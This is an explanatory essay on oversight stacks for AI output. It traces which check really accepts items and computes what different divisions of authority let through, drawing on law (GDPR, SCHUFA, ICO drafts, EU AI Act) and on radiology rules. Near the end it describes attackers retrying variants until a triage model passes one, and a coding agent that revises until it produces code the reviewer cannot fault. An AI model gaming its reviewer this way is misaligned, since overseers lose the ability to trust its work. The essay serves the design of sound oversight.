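# Separating Triage from Final Acceptance in AI Oversight

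## What triage and final acceptance mean in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, to prevent harmful output from taking effect, or at least from staying in effect for long. AI systems now produce more code, text and actions than people can review, so many organisations check in stages. A fast check, usually done by another model, covers everything. A slower and more accurate check covers part of what remains. Whoever designs these checks has to decide whether the fast one may only sort output, reject it or pass it to the slower check, or whether it may also accept output.

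Suppose a developer asks a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) to speed up a slow page in an online shop. The agent rewrites forty lines and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. A few seconds later, a small, cheap model reads the forty lines and comments that it found no problems. The change has not reached the product yet, because it still has to be merged. A colleague might merge it after reading it properly, or a larger model might merge it after running the tests and trying to break the page. The team might also have a configuration setting that automatically merges anything the small model did not flag. In that case, the small model's review determines whether the change is accepted, even if everyone on the team thinks of it as a first look.

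Organizations are under pressure to put a quick first check at the front of the review queue. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each human-landed change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

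### Four powers

An *oversight stack* is the sequence of checks that an AI output or action goes through before or soon after it takes effect. An *item* is one thing to judge, such as a code change, an agent's request to delete a file, or a post on a social network. The *triage check* is the first check, which uses few resources and covers all or most items. The *final check* is slower, uses more resources, and is meant to settle whether an item is accepted.

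A check can have any of four powers: to order the queue so that the riskiest items come up first, to reject an item, to *escalate* an item (send it to a more accurate check), and to accept an item, which then takes effect with no further check. The first three make up *triage authority*, and the fourth is *acceptance authority*. *Automatic approval* means that a model or a rule accepts an item without a person or any other final check.

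Wrong acceptances are harder to catch than wrong rejections or escalations. If a check rejects a good change, the author will usually notice and complain. If it escalates one unnecessarily, the final check takes some time but corrects the mistake. If it accepts a bad change, no further review is scheduled, so the mistake is found through the damage it causes or a later audit, if at all.

The wording of a verdict does not confer any of these powers. "Ready to merge" is a remark or an approval depending on what the surrounding software does with it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) states that the AI reviewer's assessment "alone does not count toward merge requirements", and an administrator must enable the kind of approval that does. Researchers who use models as judges often fail to distinguish an assessment from an approval. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026)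 argues that standard pipelines treat the judge's verdict as the system's commitment, and so fail to separate generating a verdict from authorising it. This causes problems when the evidence is mixed, because a strong judge can recognise the conflict and still choose one side if the prompt or the list of permitted labels requires it.

Whether advice is harmless or dangerous can therefore depend on the arrangement. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for grading the advice that models give to industrial plant operators, uses three levels of authority. An advisory model may explain, prioritise and suggest escalation. A supervised model may propose bounded corrections for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous model may propose actions inside a fixed operating envelope, with hard safety limits around it. Technically useful advice fails if it exceeds the model's level, and the model cannot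 raise its own level by claiming that the situation requires it.

### Why "filter" is the wrong word

People tend to call the low-effort check a filter. A filter rejects the items it removes, but it also accepts the items it lets through, unless a later check actually reads them. Without that later check, a team that installs a filter is also using it to approve everything else, though the team may feel that it has only removed bad items.

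In web security, for example, *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) describes pipelines in which a fast model sees every request to a website and can close it as harmless, raise an alert, or escalate it to a slower examiner. If the fast model closes an attack, the attack never reaches the slower examiner, so that examiner's skill makes no difference. In some installations the fast model reads only a copy of the traffic, so a request that it closes has already reached the application.

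*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of language models that sort malware from harmless programs, builds this point into its scoring. The models can answer malicious, suspicious or benign. For triage, the study counts malware as correctly handled if the model answers malicious or suspicious, and a harmless program as correctly handled only if the model clears it by answering benign. The score is the average of the two success rates, so a model that escalates everything gets 0.5, no better than chance. The score therefore measures how well the model decides what to clear, and so how well it works as an accepter.

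A design meant to be careful can still hand over final acceptance. *HydroJEV* (2026) uses a fast model to screen sensor data from water networks for attacks and faults. Because the worst mistake is to dismiss a real attack or fault as harmless, the design lets the fast model make the final decision only when its verdict is harmless, and passes everything else to another judge. But making a harmless verdict final is acceptance, so the fast model can still make the worst mistake without review. A second version of the design addresses this by accepting a harmless verdict only when another method agrees.

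### Ten thousand items

To compare arrangements using the same numbers, suppose that 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are bad. The triage check flags 90 of the bad items and 495 of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of bad items that a check, or a whole stack, lets through. If the triage check here accepts whatever it does not flag, it lets through 10 of the 100 bad items, a miss rate of 10%. Real checks can miss many more. To illustrate how Meta's risk score works, Adams and colleagues give a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause production incidents, a miss rate of 40%.

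The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good items that a check flags or blocks. Here it is 495 of 9,900, or 5%. In medical terms, this check has a sensitivity of 90%, the share of bad items it catches, and a specificity of 95%, the share of good items it lets through.

The *base rate* is the share of bad items among everything that arrives, in this case 1%. If only 10 of the 10,000 items were bad, the same check would flag 9 bad items and about 500 good ones. About one in 56 flagged items would then be bad, compared with one in six or seven at the 1% base rate. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite an old result from intrusion detection that, at realistic base rates, even a small false-alarm rate overwhelms the analysts. Tired analysts are a poor final check, so too many false alarms at triage can lead to missed bad items later.

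*Fidelity* is how closely a check's verdicts match the truth, measured on items whose answer is known. A team might plant fifty known bugs in old code and count how many the reviewer finds, then run it on fifty clean changes and count the false alarms. Checks that take fewer resources tend to have lower fidelity. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robot behaviour and found that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more frequent it is, the less anyone can learn about the task from a high score. Human judgment is among the most resource-intensive checks, but it is close to what people want from the robot. Signals that a model already computes about itself take almost no extra resources, but they describe the model more than the task. The survey compares broad families of verifiers within robotics, where success is hard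 to observe, so it gives a reason to expect the same trade-off in code or content but does not establish it there.

Fidelity also depends on whether a model is doing triage or giving a final verdict. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic test of whether models can detect insider threats in a company, found that eight of ten models tied at triage, with a score of 0.80 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. When the same eight gave final verdicts, two scored 1.0 and six stayed at 0.80. All ten models detected an attack carried out by telephone, but only two worked out that the account holder was the victim and not the culprit. A buyer who compared the eight on triage alone could not have told which of them to trust with a verdict.

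*Independence* is the degree to which two checks fail on different items and serve different interests. Suppose two checks each read all 10,000 items and each miss 10 of the bad ones. About one bad item gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but all ten do if they share a blind spot. Monperrus (2026) concedes in *The End of Code Review* that shared blind spots are a danger when one model family both writes and reviews the code. Shared interests also reduce independence. A release manager whose bonus depends on shipping by Friday is not very independent of the author, even if the two read code very differently.

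The *default outcome* is what happens to an item if no check flags it, or if the checks time out or fail. *HydroJEV* never treats a failed call to the fast model as a harmless verdict and always sends the data to review. In *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), a protocol for systems of AI agents, the system likewise pauses if the deciding authority is unavailable, rather than falling back on local approval. The opposite default is easy to build by accident. For example, if a check only sets the order of review but unread items take effect at midnight, the check has in effect accepted any low-ranked items that reviewers do not reach.

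### Accounting and medicine

The idea of keeping these powers apart is much older than AI. Accountants call it separation (or segregation) of duties. The glossary entry *Separation of Duty (SOD)* from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. In *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which US federal agencies follow, GAO asks managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, and warns that collusion can defeat the separation. With AI models, the separation can also fail without collusion if two models have the same blind spot.

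Medical screening is a precedent for using a test without treating its result as final. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, adopted a 1951 definition under which a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic" and people with suspicious results must go on to a physician. But the precedent applies only to positive results. People with a normal result go home, and the World Health Organization's guide *Screening programmes* (2020) notes that some of them have the disease and may then ignore its symptoms. In the vocabulary above, a screening test has no authority to reject but full authority to accept until the next appointment.

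### Three positions

The *strict rule* is that checks that use few resources can be used to rank, reject and escalate items, but never to accept them. Every item must pass an independent and more accurate check before it takes effect.

Under the *tiered rule*, checks that take little effort may accept low-risk items, while riskier items go on to a final check. Its defenders regard accurate checking as scarce and want to use it where a mistake would do the most harm.

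The *replacement view* is that a good model check should replace the person who decides acceptance wherever it performs better. On this view, relying on a weaker human check takes more time and lets more errors through.

Each position has working examples. *FedReady* (2026), a system in which AI agents help to bring separate sites into a federation, builds the strict rule into its interfaces: an agent's output never counts as a verifier's result, and the software accepts a contract or a piece of code only after its own checks have passed on that exact version. GitHub took a related position in *Code review in the age of AI* (2025), writing that developers would always make the final decision to merge. Meta's system follows the tiered rule, landing qualifying low-risk changes without human review and sending higher-risk ones to people. For the replacement view, Monperrus argues that people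 who review agent-written code approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives little assurance, but would still keep human approval for high-risk changes and regulated code. McCarthy (2026), writing for the software company StrongDM in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, goes further with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

The strict rule and the replacement view conflict less than they seem to. The strict rule bars cheap checks from giving final acceptance, but it does not require a person to make the final check, and in *FedReady* software makes it. A small model that sorts, followed by an expensive, independent model that accepts, could satisfy both views, provided the expensive model is better than the person it replaces. That has to be measured, and Monperrus synthesises existing evidence without running a new study to measure it.

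The strict rule and the tiered rule conflict. Under the tiered rule, something has to decide which items are low-risk, and it has to do so with little effort or the rule would save no work. Once low-risk items skip the final check, a wrong label can be enough to let a bad item in. The case for the tiered rule therefore depends on how often the labels are wrong and how much harm a mislabelled item can do before somebody notices.

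## Finding out which check really decides

A wrong label lets a bad item in only if nothing after the label stops it. Written policies are a poor guide to whether anything will, because they describe what the checks are for. The conditions under which an item takes effect are usually in merge settings, timeout rules and error-handling code, which several people may have written at different times. Finding out who accepts items therefore requires following some of them through the stack.

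### Following four items

Finding the deciding check starts at the point of effect, when the code merges, the message goes out or the money moves. The next step is to list every route by which an item can get there, including routes for emergencies and trusted accounts. The last step is to follow four items along those routes: one that nobody flags, one whose review times out, one that arrives while the checker is down, and one whose final reviewer sees the triage score before judging it.

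Finding the check that really decides starts with asking, for each item, what takes effect and who or what could have stopped it. A person or a check could have stopped the item only if they received it before it took effect, had the time and information to judge it, and had the power to block it. A manager who could have opened the file, but had no reason to, does not count. The settings give a first answer, but they may contain exceptions, so it helps to send a harmless test item down each route and compare the result with the logs of real items.

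In the online shop described earlier, if automatic merging is on, nobody else receives an unflagged change, so nobody could have stopped it. If it is off, the trace has to establish who merges the change, since the author may also be allowed to.

Timeouts matter most for flagged items, because those items wait for review. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the triage check flags 585, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. Suppose reviewers read 400 of the 585 before a deadline, and the other 185 then take effect. If the reviewers read in no particular order, about 28 bad items get in unread, nearly three times as many as the 10 that the triage check missed. The triage check flagged those 28 correctly, but they took effect because the deadline passed. If the software blocks unread items instead, the reviewers keep acceptance authority, but the team gets a backlog.

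Switching the checker off in a test copy of the system and submitting an item shows what happens when the checker is down. The item may wait, go to the final check, or pass straight through. A partial failure is also worth testing, in which the checker returns an empty answer and the software treats the item as clean because it wasn't flagged. If the 10,000 items arrive evenly over a day and pass straight through during an outage, an outage of less than two and a half hours lets in 10 bad items, as many as the working check misses in a full day.

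The hardest items to trace are those whose reviewer sees the triage score first, because the log will show that a person approved them. The score decided the outcome if that person would have decided differently without it. A team can test for this with an experiment. For example, it could plant 50 bad items that the triage check has marked low-risk and show reviewers the mark on 25 of them. If the reviewers catch 20 of the 25 without the mark and only 8 of the 25 with it, the mark is deciding many of the cases, even though a person signed off on every one. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the triage check is not enough to establish this, since two good checks agree most of the time anyway.

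### The resulting arrangements

Most stacks come out of this exercise as one of four arrangements, or a mixture of them. The table uses the same 10,000 items.

| Arrangement | What happens to the 9,415 unflagged items | What happens to the 585 flagged items | Who accepts the unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | They wait for whoever normally accepts items | They wait for the same person, with a warning attached | Whoever accepted items before the triage check existed, possibly the author |
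| Every item finally checked | They wait for the final check | The triage check rejects them or sends them to the final check | The final check |
| Only flagged items finally checked | They take effect at once | They wait for the final check | The triage check |
| Automatic approval | They take effect at once | They stay blocked or go back to the author | The triage check |

Limiting the triage check to advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The check cannot accept an item, but nothing guarantees that anyone else will examine it. If authors can merge their own work, a model's comment may be the only scrutiny it gets.

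When only flagged items get a final check, a team can accurately report either that people review everything the model flags as risky or that the model approves 94% of items by itself. The second description is more useful for judging the system because it identifies the items for which the model's decision is final.

One stack can also use different arrangements at different times. It may check every item on weekdays and let a timeout approve whatever is left on Sunday night. The arrangement can shift over the months as reviewers come to trust the score, even if nobody changes a setting.

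### A credit score as a decision

Courts and regulators have faced a similar problem with decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies could easily avoid this restriction if they could describe a score as advice and leave the final step to someone else.

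The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

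The Wiesbaden court asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. It had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. On that basis the CJEU held that the score played a determining role, so producing it was itself a decision. The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

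The finding about refusals gives no percentage, and the CJEU took it from the Wiesbaden court without testing it. It also covers only low scores. A bank might refuse almost everyone with a low score but still examine everyone with a high one, so a low score would in practice decide the outcome and a high score would not. Anyone tracing a stack of checks should measure the effects of low and high scores separately.

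The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If scoring were merely preparatory, only the bank would be making a decision, so only the bank would have to explain the logic to the applicant. But the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency, which does know, would not have to explain it. A similar gap can open in an oversight stack when a model's supplier describes its output as advice and the team using it blames the model for a bad acceptance.

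In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the result but criticises how much it depends on what the recipient does with the score. The same score can count as a decision if a bank relies on it alone, but only as an input if the bank weighs it with other evidence. A credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit agency score as a decision, and points to a US statute that requires agencies to disclose scores however they are later used.

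That is a serious objection to a rule that assigns duties in advance. It matters much less to someone examining a particular stack, who can look at what the recipient does. If anything, the dependence on the recipient is correct, since "ready to merge" can be a remark or an approval depending on how the recipient treats it. A supplier therefore cannot guarantee that its product is only advisory.

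The trace is simpler when one company both produces the flag and acts on it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cut off their income from Uber. The flag took effect, and nobody could have stopped it. The fine also covers Uber's failure to give drivers enough information, and Uber has appealed.

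### Meaningful human involvement

Unlike Uber, many organisations do have a human reviewer, and the law must then distinguish a real review from a formality. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the EU position to 2017 guidelines under which human involvement must be more than "a token review". The UK has now put a version of this requirement into statute, in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under that article, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

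The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine, provided they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The UK test depends more than the SCHUFA test on what the human does, and less on how strongly the outcome follows the score, although the two will often give the same result.

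The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the person reviewing an automated decision (ADM is automated decision-making) should have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person affected. These conditions are nearly the same as those for someone who "could have stopped" an item in the trace.

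The ICO also rejects two common defences, the first being that people designed the system. Design happens long before any individual case, so it cannot change the result in that case. The draft does allow that a simple rule, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, is the decision of the person who set it. By analogy, if a team lets all spelling corrections in its documentation merge automatically, and a fixed rule can recognise them, the team has decided to accept them, but if a model has to judge whether a change is harmless, the model is making the decision.

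The other defence is spot-checking. The ICO considers it insufficient because the decisions that nobody checks still lack human involvement. The same limit applies to the *pass audit*, a final check of a random sample of the items that triage let through. A pass audit can measure how many bad items get past triage, but triage still decides on every item outside the sample.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of sifting in which a recruitment tool scores candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Decisions about the greens can have meaningful human involvement within the same process, because the manager weighs up those candidates'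 answers.

This is the reverse of the usual arrangement in AI oversight, where people read the flagged items and the unflagged ones pass. In both arrangements, the score determines the outcome for whichever group nobody reviews. The law on automated decisions focuses mostly on rejection because a rejected candidate or borrower bears the harm, but for a team that oversees AI output, acceptance is the greater risk.

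The ICO found that most of the employers it engaged with regarded their tools as decision support, while the evidence indicated that these employers were making solely automated decisions. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the regulator had talked to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily. The sample is small and not random, and the finding doesn't include how many reviewers skipped the low scores, but it is a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites survey figures in which 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and 67% report significant checking. A manager who only glances at candidates rated red could truthfully report checking the outputs.

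Putting items in order can also count as a decision. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats this triage as automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved. The order of treatment can matter a great deal to a patient, even though the software turns no one away. Letting a triage check order the queue is therefore safe only if the items at the back can wait.

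All this guidance is still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator has also been collecting evidence on AI agents for a statutory code. But the statutory test already applies, and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

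UK law sometimes accepts a human check after the decision has been made. The *Data Protection Act 2018* uses the same test for law enforcement, but lets authorities omit the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means.

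### Preparatory tasks and human oversight in the AI Act

The EU AI Act takes up the idea that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA, that some automated work is only preparatory. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that Annex III lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's recitals give modest examples, such as indexing files or translating documents.

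A triage model that scores people cannot use this exemption, because under the same article a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants by predicted performance is one example. For other tools, the exemption depends on the task the provider intends the system to perform, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on what the bank did with the score. A provider might sincerely intend its tool to prepare files while a busy office treats the output as the answer. Tracing how the office uses the output would reveal this, but reading the product's documentation would not.

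Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, override that output and stop the system. But the article does not generally require anyone to examine each output before it takes effect, so a stack that applies its final check only to flagged items might comply. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

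Neither article applies yet to the systems in Annex III, because an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, and Leaseurope, a trade association, adds 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, says the delay does not change the human oversight duty for Annex III systems. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Most code review falls outside Annex III, so the Act is more useful to its designers as a model than as a source of obligations.

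### Radiology software that may only reorder the queue

US medical device law has a category for software that may triage cases but has no further authority over them. Section 892.2080 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers "radiological computer aided triage and notification software", which analyses scans and alerts clinicians to those that look urgent, for instance because of a suspected stroke. The software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases".

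The four test items show how much those two conditions achieve. A radiologist still reads a scan that the software does not flag. If a clinician ignores an alert, the scan keeps its place in the queue, and if the software fails, the department works as it would without it. The rule also addresses the reviewer who sees the score first, because the software may not mark or highlight a location on the original image. The radiologist has to find the problem unaided, though an alert may still influence the reading. Software that marks suspected lesions belongs to other device classes.

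Moving flagged scans forward still moves the others back, so a stroke that the software misses may wait longer than it would have without the software. The rule also works only because someone was already reading every scan, whereas many teams overseeing AI output do not review all of it by default.

### An invented case

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to write 2,000 letters a week that settle or refuse small claims. A small model marks each letter green, amber or red. Red letters go back to the agent, and a claims handler approves the rest. The insurer's policy is that no letter leaves without human approval, so on paper every letter sent gets a final check.

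In one week the model marks 1,700 letters green, 240 amber and 60 red. An auditor follows a green letter and finds that it appears on a screen with 99 others and a button that approves them all. According to the logs, handlers spend about 50 seconds on each screen, or half a second per letter, while reading a letter properly takes about two minutes.

The auditor then follows an amber letter. Handlers open amber letters one by one and change many of them, but they reach only 200 of the 240. An old customer service rule sends any letter that has waited five days, so the other 40 go out unread. When the auditor switches off the small model in a test copy, the software fills in the missing colour with the default, green.

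To test the effect of the colour, the auditor plants 40 letters with the wrong payment, all of which the model has marked green. Handlers catch 16 of the 20 they open singly with the colour hidden, and 1 of the 20 they see on the usual screen. The experiment changes both the colour and the batch, so it cannot show which does more damage. It does show that handlers can find the errors and that the present arrangement almost entirely prevents them from doing so.

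The small model therefore accepts the green letters, the five-day rule accepts 40 of the amber ones, and a default value accepts every letter during an outage. The handlers decide on 200 of the 2,000 letters. The insurer would also struggle to show meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft criteria for green letters that refuse a claim.

Two of the repairs are easy. The software can hold an overdue letter instead of sending it, and can treat a missing colour as amber. The green letters are a harder problem, because reading all 1,700 would take about 57 hours a week. The insurer can pay for those hours, or find a more accurate check that takes fewer hours. Otherwise it should acknowledge that the small model is approving the green letters, and find out how many bad ones the model lets through.

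## Calculating what each division of authority lets through

The number of bad items that get past a stack of checks depends on each check's miss rate and on which items reach the final check. The triage check's miss rate is m1, and the final check's is m2.

### Two formulas

Suppose that only flagged items go to the final check. A bad item can then get in by either of two routes. Triage may fail to flag it, with probability m1, in which case it takes effect at once. Or triage flags it, with probability 1 − m1, and the final check wrongly clears it, with probability m2. Adding the two routes gives the stack's miss rate:

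m1 + (1 − m1)m2

The first term does not contain m2, so improving the final check cannot reduce it. The final check can clear good items that triage flagged by mistake, but it cannot catch bad items that triage let through.

Now suppose that triage rejects whatever it flags, and the final check sees everything else. A bad item gets in only if both checks miss it. If their errors are independent, so that the final check is no more likely to miss an item because triage missed it, the stack's miss rate is:

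m1 × m2

The two stacks can use the same checks. A bad item has to get past only one of them if the final check sees only flagged items, but both if the final check sees everything that triage did not reject.

### The four arrangements in numbers

In the running example, 100 of 10,000 items are bad, and triage flags 90 of the bad items and 495 of the good ones, so m1 is 10%. Suppose the final check misses 5% of bad items and, for simplicity, never blocks a good one.

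| Arrangement | Bad items accepted | Final reviews | Good items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check of all items | 5 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Triage rejects, final check of every survivor | 0.5 | 9,415 | 495 |
| Final check of flagged items only | 14.5 | 585 | 0 |
| Triage decides alone | 10 | 0 | 495 |

Sending flagged items to a final check lets in more bad items than letting triage reject them outright. Ten bad items get in unflagged either way, and the reviewers wrongly clear another 4.5 of the 90 that triage caught. They also accept 495 good items that triage would have rejected. That may be an excellent trade, but human review of flagged items mostly reduces false alarms, even if a team calls it a safety measure.

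Letting triage reject items before the final check reduces the number of bad items that get through to 0.5, from 5 when the final check covers everything. It also turns away 110 good items for each extra bad one stopped. This is tolerable if the author of a code change can fix it and resubmit in ten minutes, but much less so if the items are people's posts or insurance claims.

Real final checks also block some good items. If this one blocked 2% of the good items it received, it would block 198 when applied to every item and about 10 when applied only to flagged items.

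### A weak final check, and shared blind spots

These results depend heavily on the final check being good. It could instead catch only 13.6% of bad items, a rate from published research, which would make m2 86.4%. Or it could still miss only 5% of bad items overall, but all 5 of its misses could be among the 10 that triage missed.

| Arrangement | Bad accepted, good final check | Bad accepted, weak final check | Bad accepted, shared blind spots |
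|---|---|---|---|
| Final check of all items | 5 | 86.4 | 5 |
| Triage rejects, final check of every survivor | 0.5 | 8.6 | 5 |
| Final check of flagged items only | 14.5 | 87.8 | 10 |
| Triage decides alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the final check is weak, triage alone does far better than a final check of everything. Sending flagged items to the weak check gives the worst result, because it clears about 78 of the 90 bad items that triage had caught. These results are the strongest support for the replacement view, because they show the harm of letting a poor reviewer overrule a good model. The strict rule is defensible here only if triage keeps the power to reject, and the team must then do 9,415 reviews to catch 1.4 more bad items, or about 6,900 reviews for each.

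If the two checks share blind spots, 5 bad items get past both instead of 0.5. That is no better than the final check alone, so triage rejects 495 good items without reducing the number of bad ones accepted.

Language models share many blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people, and measured how strongly each pair of models' errors correlated, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In general, k judges with an average correlation of φ carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items, and they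 were wrong on 29 of these. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

Some of those items are ambiguous, but Kohli found that shared difficulty with hard items explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. If the two checks in the running example had a correlation of 0.39 on bad items, about 3 such items would get past both, six times as many as if the checks were independent. Kohli's task is very different from code review, so this is only a rough indication of scale.

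An average correlation can also make a useful check look redundant. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that Kohli's measure is not designed to detect value concentrated in a small, identifiable group of items. In an oversight stack, that group is the 10 bad items that triage missed. A test suite might raise nearly all the same false alarms as triage, and so look redundant on average, but catch 8 of those 10. Running the proposed final check on known bad items that triage has passed would directly measure how many it catches.

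### When automatic approval is worth it

Reviewing all 9,415 unflagged items takes a lot of work, and most of it finds nothing. Let p be the chance that an item is bad given that triage passed it, L the loss from accepting a bad item, and C the cost of one final check. A review prevents a loss only if the item is bad and the reviewer catches it. Automatic approval is therefore worth it when:

p × (1 − m2) × L < C

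Here m2 has to be the final check's miss rate on items that triage passed, which may be higher than its overall miss rate. In the example, p is 10 in 9,415, and an independent final check would catch 9.5 of those 10, so about one review in 991 catches a bad item. If a review costs $20, the team spends about $19,800 for each bad item it catches. If the average bad item does less than $19,800 in damage, the team loses money by reviewing.

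The break-even loss depends heavily on the inputs. If the final check tends to miss the same bad items as triage and catches only 5 of the 10, the break-even loss rises to about $37,700. With the weak check, it is about $138,000. If only 10 of the 10,000 items are bad to begin with, it is about $200,000 even with the good check. C should also include the cost of delay. If waiting for review costs $30 an item on top of the reviewer's $20, the good check breaks even at about $49,600.

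The worse the final check, the stronger the case for skipping it. The formula is right about what to do with a bad final check, but a team that has only ever had a bad one may conclude that its unflagged items don't need checking, when they need a better check.

### Harm that breaks the average

The break-even rule compares a cost with an average loss. It can go badly wrong when the harm is rare, irreversible or deliberate.

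Suppose that out of every 1,000 bad items that triage passes, 999 cost $500 each and one costs $50 million. The true average is about $50,500, well above the $19,800 break-even, so the team should review. But a team that looks back over its last 100 bad items has a 90% chance of finding no $50 million item among them. In that case, it would estimate the average at $500 and switch the reviews off.

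Even a team that knew the true average might be wrong to rely on it. Skipping the reviews saves $188,300 per 10,000 items, so the savings from about 265 such batches would pay for one $50 million loss, but that doesn't help a company that the loss would bankrupt. Whether a change can be undone matters for the same reason. L is one hour's damage if the team can undo a bad change within the hour, but nobody can cap the loss after a change deletes the only copy of a database or publishes a secret key.

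An attacker can raise p by designing items to get past triage, and the figure of 10 in 9,415 comes from items that nobody designed that way. The attacker can also keep submitting variants until triage passes one. If each variant has an independent 10% chance, at least one of 20 will pass 88% of the time, and the attacker can then reuse it. With an independent final check after triage, each variant has a 0.5% chance, and at least one of 20 will pass both checks only about 10% of the time.

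Wan and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of robot verifiers. A score's errors tend to average out when it is used to sort behaviour produced without reference to it, but when a training process or a search pushes towards high scores, one rare region where the score is wrong can make it unusable. This can happen without malice. A coding agent told to keep revising until the reviewer stops objecting is running such a search, and some of what it finds will be better code, while the rest will merely be code that the reviewer cannot fault.

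### Setting the threshold

So far m1 has been fixed, but most triage checks produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. The table adds two invented thresholds to the running example. In each case, only flagged items go to the good final check.

| Setting | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Final reviews | Bad items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to avoid false alarms | 20 | 10 | 30 | 81 |
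| Running example | 90 | 495 | 585 | 14.5 |
| Tuned to avoid misses | 99 | 2,970 | 3,069 | 6 |

In the bottom row, the tiered rule lets in 6 bad items, only one more than a final check of all 10,000, and needs less than a third as many reviews. This is the strongest case for the rule, but some checks can reach a 1% miss rate only by flagging nearly everything.

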